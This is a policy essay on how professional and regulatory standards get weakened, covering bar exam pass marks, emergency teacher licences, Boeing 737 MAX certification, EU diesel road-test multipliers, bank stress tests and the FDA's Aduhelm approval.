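The comparison between states is also poor evidence against a modest effect, because the data cover all practising lawyers and only a small minority of them scored between a high pass mark and a low one. By a rough calculation (set out in the table below), even Anderson and Muller's formula implies that a pass mark of 1330 would raise the share of California lawyers with a disciplinary record after 35 years only from about 5% to about 6%. Differences between state systems could easily hide a rise that small. The comparison is still good evidence against a dramatic effect.

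### The people who failed

A pass mark protects the public by keeping some people out of a profession, and researchers can't observe how those people would have performed. Everyone in Anderson and Muller's data had passed in California, including graduates of schools whose estimated average was far below the mark, so their figure of 19% at 1330 is an extrapolation. They suspect the true figure is higher, because the weakest graduates of those schools never became lawyers, but say it could be nearer 15% if the relationship is a straight line.

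Selection can also make a good exam look like a poor predictor of performance. In the invented exam from the first section, 34% of candidates pass with a cut of 104. If the correlation between scores and later performance were 0.5 among all candidates, it would be about 0.29 among those who pass, because their scores vary only about half as much. A researcher who studied only licensed practitioners would therefore find that scores explained less than 9% of the variation in performance, compared with 25% among all candidates.

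The best way around this problem is to study people who failed and practised anyway. In 2008, Massachusetts introduced a demanding maths test for primary and special education teachers, then used an emergency rule to let some candidates who failed teach conditionally. LeGeros (2013) compared the results of 130 teachers with the progress of their 2,640 pupils and found that the test predicted how much the pupils learned.

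California has been producing similar evidence about lawyers since 2020, when it lowered its bar exam pass mark from 1440 to 1390. The State Bar has the scores and could compare the discipline records of lawyers who scored between 1390 and 1439 with those of lawyers who scored just above 1440. But lawyers have rarely been disciplined in their first decade of practice, and if that continues, the comparison won't show much until well into the 2030s.

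### Lawyers who never took the exam

Markovic (2022), in *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?*, counts 32 states and the District of Columbia that once let graduates of certain law schools practise without a bar exam, an arrangement called diploma privilege. Four states abolished it in the 1980s, each for graduates of a single law school. Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, compared changes in sanctions among those schools' graduates with changes among lawyers in nearby states whose rules stayed the same. He found little difference in the first ten years of practice, but within 25 years the exam requirement had reduced the share of lawyers with a public sanction from 5.1% to 3.9%, according to the paper's conclusion as reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Rozema* (2021).

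That is 12 fewer sanctioned lawyers per 1,000, but other changes may explain part of the difference. Around the same time, the same states introduced changes such as an ethics exam and new rules on applicants with felony convictions. Rozema also had to estimate how many lawyers were in some of the groups.

Wisconsin still has diploma privilege, and Markovic found that lawyers admitted through it had the same rate of public discipline as those who took the bar exam there. This comparison is weaker than Rozema's, because the two groups went to different law schools and may do different work.

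In 2020, because of the pandemic, states licensed over 1,000 new lawyers without requiring them to pass the bar exam (Bloomberg Tax, *Over 1,000 New Lawyers Get Licenses Without Taking Bar Exam*). Utah was first and required 360 hours of supervised work. Washington, Oregon and Louisiana followed. Washington required no supervised hours and included people who had already failed the exam (Washington Lawyer, 2020), while Oregon accepted only 2020 graduates of its own three law schools and of schools elsewhere with high pass rates.

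No study of these lawyers' disciplinary records seems to have been published, and an early one would show little because public sanctions are rare. At the rates in Rozema's study, about 17 of every 1,000 lawyers admitted without an exam would be publicly sanctioned within ten years, compared with 8 to 20 of every 1,000 who had passed one.

### Emergency teaching licences

Results come faster in teaching because pupils sit tests every year. In June 2020 Massachusetts created an emergency licence that required only a bachelor's degree. Before then, new teachers normally also had to pass the state's licence tests to get a provisional licence. The fuller initial licence required a training programme as well.

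*Teacher Licensure and Workforce Quality* (Chi, Bacher-Hicks and colleagues, 2024) covers newly hired teachers in 2021–22. School administrators rated 82% of the 1,766 with emergency licences as proficient or better. These teachers were 5.7 percentage points more likely to be rated below proficient than new colleagues in the same school who held initial licences, but they didn't differ significantly from provisional licence holders. Chi and colleagues also measured pupils' progress relative to others with similar past scores, and found no significant difference in maths or English once they allowed for the kinds of pupils each teacher had.

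Most of these emergency teachers had already worked in the state's public schools, enrolled in a training programme or at least attempted a licence test. Those who had done none of these numbered only 36. Their pupils' average progress in English was about five percentile points lower than that of pupils whose teachers had initial licences, but there was no significant difference in maths.

New Jersey tried a narrower waiver, which let people with some teacher training postpone their licence exams for a year. Pupils of these teachers did at least as well as those of other new teachers, but the Learning Policy Institute, an education research organisation, points out that the test-score data covered only 58 temporarily licensed teachers.

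Newer research on Massachusetts is less encouraging. Ben Backes and three colleagues at CALDER, an education data research centre, followed teachers who entered on emergency licences between 2021 and 2023. NCTQ, an advocacy group that supports licence tests, summarises their findings in *Good Intentions, Worrisome Results*. Pupils of emergency teachers scored significantly lower in maths and science than others in the same school and year. In primary maths, the shortfall for pupils whose teachers got their licences later in the pandemic was about as large as the gap between having a first-year teacher and having one in their fifth or sixth year. Reading scores showed no difference, which doesn't fit well with the weak English results in the earlier study.

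The researchers think the applicants had changed. Of the earliest applicants, 60% had already passed their first licence tests and a quarter had enrolled in a training programme. In later cohorts, only about half as many had any such background. The waiver stayed the same, but because later applicants were less prepared, its good first-year results were a poor guide to its third year.

Waivers may not have increased the number of teachers much either. Dan Goldhaber, another CALDER researcher, told Education Week (2025) that there was no definitive evidence that states that waived licence tests had a larger supply of teachers, although the data were consistent with a small increase. Massachusetts did attract newcomers, including people who had previously failed the tests, and its emergency teachers were more racially diverse than other new teachers.

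### Unequal pass rates

In 2022, 83% of white candidates passed a US bar exam at their first attempt, compared with 75% of Asian, 69% of Hispanic and 57% of Black candidates, according to figures attached to González's memo to his fellow justices in Washington State. The gap remains when people retake the exam. Winick and colleagues followed 85,727 candidates in California and found that, with a pass mark of 1440, 80.5% of white candidates eventually passed, compared with 53.1% of Black candidates.

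Critics of high pass marks argue that part of this gap reflects what candidates can afford. A preparation course can cost up to $4,000, and candidates who study for the recommended 400 to 600 hours may have to give up months of pay. Washington State Bar News' *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point in support of an alternative to the exam. Markovic writes that some states abolished diploma privilege specifically to keep Black graduates out. In the critics' view, a high pass mark shuts out minority candidates without measurably benefiting the public.

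Defenders of the exam can reply that a test should be judged by how well it predicts competence. Someone who had less time to study may know less law, and a client needs a lawyer who knows it. Winick and colleagues write that pass rates on an objective exam should become equal over time, but this follows only if every group arrives equally well prepared. A smaller gap in pass rates between groups at a lower mark doesn't prove that the exam is biased either, since the gap disappears on any test that everybody passes.

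A review of 20 California exams checked whether individual questions affected groups differently and found no major concerns. Such reviews usually compare people with similar overall scores, so they can miss a disadvantage that affects the whole exam.

The reply is sound in principle, but it requires evidence that people who score 1440 make better lawyers than people who score 1390. Without that evidence, the state is excluding Black candidates at a higher rate for no known benefit. Disciplinary records may never provide that evidence, because investigators may treat lawyers of different races differently, a possibility that Anderson and Muller also raise.

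### Small and large reductions

The table combines Anderson and Muller's formula with Winick and colleagues' count of the people who would have passed at each mark between 2009 and 2018. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes 5% of those who passed at 1440 will have a disciplinary record after 35 years, and that each additional lawyer has the risk the formula gives for their score.

| Pass mark | Eventually pass | Additional lawyers | White–Black gap in pass rates | Risk for someone exactly at the mark | Share of all these lawyers with a record |
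|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1440 | 75.8% | – | 27.4 points | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| 1390 | 80.2% | 3,760 | 24.7 points | 12.7% | 5.3% |
| 1350 | 86.0% | 8,734 | 19.4 points | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| 1330 | 88.2% | 10,564 | 18.0 points | 19.2% | 6.2% |
| 1300 | 90.9% | 12,907 | 14.5 points | 23.3% | 6.7% |

Cutting the pass mark from 1440 to 1390 hardly changes the overall discipline rate, even by the estimates of the best-known defenders of the higher mark. About 400 of the 3,760 additional lawyers would face discipline at some point in 35 years. The cut also narrows the racial gap by less than three points. None of these studies measures the harm clients could suffer from poor work that nobody reports, so the evidence doesn't show whether a cut of this size has harmed the public.

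The table's figures depend on the same people taking the exam, so they are less reliable for large reductions. Anderson and Muller warn that law schools might enrol weaker students once the exam stopped screening them out, and the case of the later emergency teachers in Massachusetts suggests that this is a real danger. Rozema found only a modest effect from having no exam at all, but the lawyers he studied had still graduated from established law schools, so his result is weak evidence about opening a profession to people without that training. Bellwether (2025), an education consultancy that reviewed the pandemic teaching licences, likewise concludes that targeted measures can reduce some of the risks, while broad and indefinite waivers involve greater trade-offs.

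## How were aircraft and car standards waived or loosened?

Manufacturers need approval for a design before they can sell it. A mistaken approval affects far more people than a mistake over one lawyer's licence, because the factory builds many copies of the design. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 of its 737 MAX airliners by the end of September 2026, according to The Tribune's *Boeings 737-10 receives FAA certification, deliveries expected to begin in coming months*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States by issuing type certificates, certified the first MAX in March 2017. One MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

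### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Boeing's own staff did most of the certification work on the MAX. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, the FAA and the manufacturer first settle which rules apply to the new model. The FAA then keeps some of the certification tasks and delegates the rest. On a delegated task, an "authorised representative", a Boeing employee with the FAA's permission to act on its behalf, decides whether the design complies. The FAA should review this work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, before it issues the certificate.

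The FAA has delegated certification work to manufacturers for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same, because the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. That record suggests delegation can work, though most of the aircraft flying in those years probably got their certificates under earlier arrangements.

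The current arrangement dates from 2005 and took full effect in 2009. Before then, an engineer with delegated powers dealt directly with a contact at the FAA. Now Boeing appoints and manages its own representatives, and its managers stand between them and the FAA's experts. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives at the time of the inquiries. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or about one for every 60 representatives.

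Delegation changes who judges whether a plane meets the standard but leaves the standard alone. The FAA intended to delegate routine work and keep whatever was new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### What the industry asked Congress for

Manufacturers wanted more delegation. They complained that slow FAA approvals put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors, according to Claims Journal (2019). Boeing reported spending $15 million on federal lobbying across all its interests in 2018. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) found in Senate filings that the company also hired outside lobbyists specifically to push delegation.

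The result was a few paragraphs in the 463-page FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018. The New York Times' *Before Deadly Crashes, Boeing Pushed for Law That Undercut Oversight* (2019) described them as one of Boeing's biggest lobbying wins. Boeing had helped write a report that congressional aides consulted while drafting the law, and the industry had worked to persuade Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington State to introduce the language, according to a summary of the investigation in the International Business Times. Understanding Society's *Regulatory delegation at the FAA* (2019) reprints a remark by Doug Anderson, a former FAA lawyer, that the act "mandated regulatory capture".

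The statute directed the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions in a manufacturer's approved procedures manual, unless an inspection or investigation later showed that safety required a limit. The FAA could still take work back, but it now had to justify doing so. AirInsight's *Congress has created a costly international patchwork quilt* (2019), an industry commentary, overstated the change by claiming that the FAA could no longer decide whether to delegate.

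The 2018 law didn't cause the crashes. The President signed it in October 2018, weeks before the first crash and a year and a half after the FAA had certified the MAX. By then the FAA had delegated most of the certification work under its existing powers. Congress had encouraged this delegation in a 2012 law that told the agency to work with industry on streamlining certification.

### What the inquiries found

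Both crashes involved MCAS, new software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions. It relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. When that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. On the Indonesian flight, it did so more than 20 times while the pilots tried to pull up.

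The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explained why the FAA knew so little about MCAS. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines are based on the assumption that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test result, but no rule required Boeing to report it, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They wrote in the minutes that if they called it a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative concurred with this approach.

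In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the removal didn't learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in a 2021 audit that Boeing's system did not make its representatives independent enough, but also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

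The criticism came from both parties. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which a Republican chaired, found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of pilots' reaction times. The tests took place after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the 737 MAX could fly again.

It's hard to say whether the FAA's own engineers would have caught the problem. The House report argues that they probably would have if they had known the details of MCAS. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA had at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents and then delegated it. But the House report also describes FAA managers who overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, on the MAX's rudder cables and on the 787's lightning protection. Keeping more of the work inside the agency would not have helped much if its managers were deferring to the company anyway.

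In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions for the agency's staff warned about the direction of policy. They wrote that it "contradicts human nature" to expect a company with so much money at stake always to judge itself correctly. Their prediction was a good one, although they also had jobs to protect.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The act requires the FAA to approve individual representatives and allows it to fine supervisors who interfere with their work.

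### The warning system that Boeing didn't have to install

The 2020 act also addressed a requirement for modern crew-alerting systems, which Boeing had already avoided once. These systems show pilots which faults have occurred and help them decide which to deal with first. They have been common in newly certified airliners since 1982, and the 737 is the only Boeing airliner family without one.

When a manufacturer changes an existing design, it normally has to meet the rules in force on the day it applies. It can ask for an exception if the change doesn't affect the area in question, if compliance would add little to safety, or if compliance is impractical. Boeing sought an exception on the grounds that compliance was impractical. In a June 2012 presentation, the company acknowledged that the existing 737 alerts would not comply with the current rule and warned of "considerable program cost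 and schedule risk". It proposed to argue that the cost was out of proportion to the safety benefit, and asked finance staff for help with "how to structure our cost story". The FAA accepted the argument.

The House report says only that some experts think a modern alerting system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two crashes. A flight the day before the Indonesian crash lends some support to this view. The same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to switch off power to the tail control that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. Pilots could therefore deal with the fault if they identified it among the many alarms. But an ordinary alerting system would not necessarily have named MCAS, so nobody can say that the exception led to deaths.

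In the 2020 act, Congress set a two-year deadline. From 27 December 2022, the FAA could not issue a type certificate for an airliner unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew set priorities. Boeing was developing two more versions, the short MAX 7 and the long MAX 10, and expected to have both certified before the deadline. By mid-2022 it was clear that at least the MAX 10 would be late.

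Boeing asked for more time, arguing that pilots who move between MAX models are safer if the cockpits are alike, and that two alerting systems in one family would make mistakes more likely. Its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, also told *Aviation Week* that the company might cancel the MAX 10.

The argument for common cockpits has some merit, since airlines move pilots between versions of the 737 and habits matter in an emergency. But the same argument would justify leaving out almost any improvement to an aircraft family that dates from 1967. A company could also make the cockpits consistent by upgrading the older planes, although that would cost more.

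Relatives of people killed in the crashes lobbied against an extension. They said Boeing had known about the deadline for two years and was again putting cost ahead of safety. The Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots, also objected. Its president, Edward Sicher, argued that a modern system would reduce the shock and confusion pilots face when several things fail at once.

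Senator Roger Wicker proposed moving the deadline to September 2024, but the annual defence bill went ahead without his amendment. Cantwell, who by then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed giving Boeing its exemption but requiring it to improve the whole MAX fleet. Congress put a version of this into the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, the government's main spending bill, which the President signed on 29 December 2022, two days after the deadline.

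The new law lifted the alerting requirement for any aircraft whose manufacturer had applied for a certificate before 27 December 2020, without naming the two models. In return, it required the MAX to have an enhanced angle-of-attack system that can detect a false reading and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. These changes address the fault behind both crashes more directly than a general alerting system would, but they don't tell a crew which of several failures to deal with first.

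In December 2023 Boeing asked the FAA for an exemption so that it could deliver the MAX 7 before fixing an engine anti-ice system that could overheat. Boeing withdrew the request in late January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight earlier that month.

ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) reported the MAX 7's approval on 3 August 2026. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026 after more than 2,000 hours of test flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* explains that the deadlines for the rest of the fleet run from the MAX 10's approval. New MAX aircraft must have the changes from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029.

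Boeing describes the MAX 10 as the first airliner to fully meet the 2020 act. That is fair of the safety assessments and human-factors work, but Boeing doesn't mention that Congress had removed the alerting requirement for this plane. The approvals came almost four years after the original deadline. Nobody knew in 2022 that certification would take that long, but the delay weakens the argument that there was no time to install a modern system. Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* reports that Boeing recently regained the authority to certify individual planes as they leave the factory.

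### Diesel cars and the multiplier

The European Union loosened a standard for diesel cars without changing the legal limit. Diesel cars may emit up to 80 milligrams per kilometre of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, set this limit in Regulation 715/2007, and it took effect for new models in September 2014.

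Until 2017, carmakers only had to meet the limit in a laboratory, where the car ran through a fixed and gentle routine on rollers. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, published on-road measurements of 15 modern diesels. They emitted about seven times the limit on average, or roughly 560 mg/km, although they had legally passed the laboratory test. A year later, US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed cars to detect a laboratory test and reduce their emissions only while it ran.

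The European Commission, the EU's executive, had been working on a road test since 2011. A technician attaches a portable analyser to the exhaust and drives the car in ordinary traffic. The regulation lets a car exceed the limit in this test by a multiple called the conformity factor:

$$\text{permitted on the road} = \text{conformity factor} \times \text{legal limit}.$$

With a factor of 2.1, a diesel car may emit 2.1 × 80 = 168 mg/km, more than double the limit.

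The Commission first proposed a factor of 1.6, falling to 1.2 after two years. The decision was largely up to the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where member-state officials vote behind closed doors. On 28 October 2015, weeks after the Volkswagen scandal broke, they settled on 2.1, falling to 1.5. The Netherlands voted against this because it thought the result was too weak. Carmakers had pressed for looser factors and more time, but their association, ACEA, still called the outcome very demanding.

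| | Conformity factor | Permitted on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, first step | 1.6 | 128 mg/km |
| Commission's proposal, second step | 1.2 | 96 mg/km |
| Adopted, new models from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Adopted, new models from January 2020 | 1.5 | 120 mg/km |
| Revised in 2018, for the 2020 step | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Revised in 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

The European Parliament voted on whether to veto the deal in February 2016, but only 317 members supported a veto, short of the 376 needed, and 323 opposed it. The factors became law that April in Commission Regulation 2016/646.

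Defenders of the factor pointed to measurement error. A portable analyser on a bumpy road is less accurate than laboratory equipment, so a car that emits 80 mg/km will sometimes measure higher. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 20 mg/km (an invented figure). The car would then fail half the time with a ceiling of 80 mg/km and about 2% of the time with a ceiling of 120.

But a car that truly emits 110 would then pass about 69% of the time. This is the same trade-off between failing compliant cars and passing non-compliant ones, and the factor favours the manufacturer. The EU could instead have kept the ceiling at 80 and left carmakers to build in a safety margin. With that ceiling, a car designed to emit 40 would also fail only about 2% of the time.

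Measurement error explains only part of the factor of 2.1. The 2016 regulation attributed 0.5 of it to the equipment, which accounts for 40 of the 88 mg/km allowed above the limit. The other 48 mg/km gave manufacturers time to adapt their cars, a reasonable aim but one unrelated to the analysers' accuracy.

The factor relaxed the legal requirement, because Regulation 715/2007 already required cars to meet the limit in normal use, even though the laboratory test did not check whether they did. But the new ceiling of 168 mg/km was still 70% below the 560 mg/km that cars were actually emitting, and the Commission could say that it had introduced the first binding road test.

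### The cities go to court

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. All three wanted to restrict dirty cars to reduce air pollution. On 13 December 2018 the General Court ruled in their favour.

The cities first had to show that the regulation directly affected them. The General Court agreed that it did, because it read EU law as preventing a city from banning cars over their emissions if they met the new rules. It then held that the Commission had exceeded its powers. Parliament and the Council had let the Commission design the tests, but only they could change the limit, which was an essential part of their law. The Commission had changed it in practice by multiplying it. The court annulled the factors for nitrogen oxides but left them in force for up to a year so that carmakers would not suddenly be without a rule.

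Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In 2019 the Commission also asked Parliament and the Council to write the factors into the main regulation, so that they would no longer depend on the Commission's own powers. Parliament demanded a lower factor that would end by September 2022. Parliament and the Council had not agreed on a text when the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided the appeal.

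On 13 January 2022 the Court of Justice set aside the earlier judgment on the question of standing. It held that the rule the cities relied on stops governments from obstructing the sale and registration of approved cars but does not stop a city from restricting traffic to protect its air. The regulation therefore didn't limit the cities' powers, and they had no right to sue. The court never decided whether the Commission was allowed to multiply the limit.

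The cities lost the case, but the court confirmed that they could keep polluting diesels out. Their 2018 victory had no lasting legal effect on the factors, which stayed in force throughout. The factor came down because a clause in the 2016 regulation required the Commission to review the margin for measurement error every year. As the equipment improved, the margin fell from 0.5 to 0.43 and then, in Regulation 2023/443, to 0.1. The present ceiling of 88 mg/km is lower than the 96 mg/km the Commission first proposed for the second step.

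### An open exemption and a quiet multiplier

Congress waived a requirement it had written itself, before the FAA had decided on either plane. The waiver therefore avoided the problem that defeated most of the Philippine bar act, in which legislators reversed decisions a court had already made. The exemption also had a date, a text and sponsors whom voters could identify. Families and pilots knew what Boeing was asking for and had months to object, and their opposition probably helped secure the changes to the rest of the fleet. The process was less open at the end, because Congress put the exemption into an enormous spending bill and never voted on it separately.

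In Europe, the published limit stayed at 80 mg/km after the decision, but the real ceiling was that limit multiplied by a factor listed in an annex, which readers had to know to look for. Officials chose the factor in a private vote, and the cities that objected turned out to have no right to sue. Even so, a multiplier that anyone can look up is easier to detect than some other ways tests can be made easier, such as milder conditions.

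The European factor, though introduced more quietly, was easier to reverse than the exemption for the MAX 7 and MAX 10. Regulators had justified the factor by measurement error, and they had to review that error against new evidence every year and lower the factor as the error shrank. The MAX exemption has no review and no expiry date. Airliners often fly for 25 years or more, so in the 2050s pilots may still be flying MAX 10s without a modern alerting system.

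## Can a test be weakened while its pass mark stays the same?

Whoever controls how a test is designed and run can make it easier without changing the pass mark. They can choose, for example, how severe a hypothetical recession is, which measurements count as evidence and how long the examiners may take. No single number sums up these choices, whereas anyone could look up Europe's conformity factor for diesel cars. In 2010, European bank supervisors combined a mild stress test with a pass mark well above the legal minimum.

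### A high pass mark and a mild crisis

In a bank stress test, supervisors invent a recession and estimate how much each bank would lose in it and how much capital it would have left. Capital is roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Supervisors compare the remaining capital with the bank's risk-weighted assets, meaning its loans and investments with the safer ones counted at less than full value.

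The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which coordinated the national authorities, published stress test results for 91 banks in July 2010. To pass, a bank's Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind, had to stay at or above 6% of its risk-weighted assets in a simulated crisis. The pass mark looked strict because, as CEBS (2010) pointed out, the legal minimum was 4%.

The imagined crisis was less severe. According to the CEBS summary reprinted by the news agency MNI (2010), banks had lost 1.5% on their corporate loans in 2009. The ordinary forecast assumed losses of 3.0% over the next two years, the same yearly rate as in 2009. The adverse scenario assumed 4.4%, about half as much again. Total losses of €566 billion would have cut the average capital ratio only from 10.3% to 9.2%. Seven banks failed, five of them in Spain, with a combined capital shortfall of €3.5 billion. Some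 analysts immediately called the test too soft (City AM, *European bank stress tests were too soft, analysts say*).

Their strongest complaint concerned government debt, which investors feared most that summer, after Greece's rescue in May. CEBS assumed losses on five-year government bonds of 23% for Greece, 14% for Portugal, 12.3% for Spain and 4.7% for Germany, according to interest.co.nz. But it applied them only to bonds in a bank's trading book, which holds what the bank may sell soon. Banks kept most of their government debt in the banking book, where they meant to hold it until repayment, and the test did not count price losses there.

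A hypothetical bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and €7 billion of Tier 1 capital. It owns €10 billion of Greek bonds, only €1 billion of which is in the trading book.

| Assumed loss on Greek bonds | Loss | Capital ratio afterwards | Result at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23%, trading book only | €0.23bn | 6.8% | Pass |
| 23%, all bonds | €2.3bn | 4.7% | Fail |
| 53.5%, all bonds | €5.35bn | 1.7% | Fail |

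The last row uses the cut that Greece actually made to the face value of its privately held bonds in March 2012.

The banking book was spared because a bank that keeps a bond until repayment loses nothing from a temporary fall in its price, and accounting rules reflect that. This treatment is sound as long as the government pays. CEBS could hardly publish a scenario in which a member state defaulted, because the EU's governments had set up a fund to prevent defaults two months earlier. That political constraint was understandable, but it did not affect how likely a default was.

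Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed the EU's July 2010 stress test. That November, Ireland agreed an €85 billion rescue programme with the EU and the International Monetary Fund, with up to €35 billion set aside for its banks, and in December the Irish state took control of Allied Irish. Harsher treatment of government bonds in the test would probably not have revealed the Irish banks' weakness, because their losses came mostly from property loans.

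The European Banking Authority, which succeeded CEBS, tightened the test the following year. It assumed that GDP would end up four percentage points below the forecast, and it made banks set aside more money against government bonds in the banking book too, according to its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011). The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July 2011 with a capital ratio of about 10%, double what it needed. In October France, Belgium and Luxembourg had to rescue it. Dexia owned a lot of southern European debt, but its immediate problem was that it could no longer renew its short-term borrowing. Neither test had a pass mark for that risk, so a higher capital threshold would have helped only if it was high enough to fail most of the banks in Europe.

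Outsiders could see much of this at the time. CEBS published the pass rule, the assumed shocks and each bank's result, and most banks disclosed how much government debt they held. An analyst who thought the assumed bond losses were too small could therefore substitute larger ones and recalculate the result. The Bank for International Settlements' review *EU bank stress tests* has "good for transparency" in its full title. But outsiders could not check how each bank and its national supervisor had estimated the losses on ordinary loans, which is where the Irish trouble lay.

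### Should banks see the exam in advance?

The US Federal Reserve no longer simply passes or fails a bank. It uses its annual stress test to set the capital each large bank must hold on top of the basic minimum:

$$\text{buffer} = \max\,(2.5\%,\ \text{fall in capital ratio under stress} + \text{one year's dividends}),$$

with the dividends also expressed as a share of risk-weighted assets. A milder scenario or a more forgiving model now lowers the requirement directly, while the formula stays the same.

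Banks have complained for years that their stress test results swing too much and that they can't see the models behind them. If the required capital buffer for a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets rises from 3% one year to 5% the next, the bank has to find another $20 billion, perhaps because of a change in a model it can't see. Banking groups sued the Federal Reserve over this secrecy in December 2024. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) then proposed opening the models and scenarios to public comment. The Federal Reserve would publish each year's scenario by 15 October and allow at least 30 days for objections.

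The banks have a reasonable case. If the yearly swings are random error, averaging two years' results reduces their standard deviation by about 29%, and banks should be able to challenge such an expensive requirement. But a bank may also have become riskier. If it needs to raise its buffer from 3% to 5%, averaging would raise it to only 4% in the first year.

Critics object more strongly to publishing the models. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who used to run bank supervision there, voted against the proposal and warned that banks would game a test they knew in advance. A bank that knows the model underestimates losses on one type of loan can buy more of those loans, which lowers its buffer without lowering its risk. During the comment period, banks also have an incentive to report where a model is too harsh but not where it is too lenient, so corrections will tend to make the models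 more lenient unless academics and other outsiders look for the opposite errors.

The 2026 scenario was severe, with unemployment rising to 10%, house prices falling by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). But in February 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted to keep every bank's existing capital buffer until 2027, so that it could first correct the models in light of the comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). For a year, then, a bank's capital requirement would not rise if it did badly on the test, or fall if it did well.

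It's too early to say whether the overhaul relaxes the standard. Outsiders should be able to find out by running the same bank through both versions of a published model and seeing how much of any drop in its buffer comes from the change in the model. They couldn't do this with the old secret test, though that test was harder for banks to game.

### Approving a drug on a different kind of evidence

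The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (sold as Aduhelm) on 7 June 2021. Biogen had run two large trials with the same design, but stopped both in March 2019 when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. When Biogen analysed more of the data, it found that high-dose patients in one trial had declined 22% less than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. In the other trial, high-dose patients did slightly worse than those on the placebo.

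Biogen explained the conflict by saying that more patients in the successful trial had received the full dose for long enough. That may be right, but the company came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and the usual way to test such an explanation is to run another trial. In November 2020, the FDA asked its committee of outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. pharmaphorum's *FDA "collaborated" with Biogen on Aduhelm approval, says inquiry* notes that no adviser voted in favour.

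The FDA then turned to accelerated approval, which allows it to approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure, a laboratory result that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the FDA accepted that as the surrogate. At the November meeting, FDA officials had told the advisers that they were not using amyloid as a surrogate, so the committee never voted on the evidence the FDA used to approve the drug.

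*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) presents the findings of an 18-month investigation by staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees. In the year from July 2019, FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, including at least 40 meetings of a joint working group, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that had opposed the approval. The true number may be higher because the FDA did not follow its own rules for documenting such contacts, according to *Congressional report* (Aboulenein, 2022). The FDA and Biogen also wrote the advisers' briefing document together.

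The agency replied that its officials had acted appropriately, though it had already begun to carry out the investigators' recommendations (Roll Call, *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug*, 2022). Regulators do need to talk to companies about complicated data. There is also a case for the approval itself, since patients with a fatal disease and no treatment that slowed it were willing to accept more uncertainty, and Congress had created accelerated approval for people in that position.

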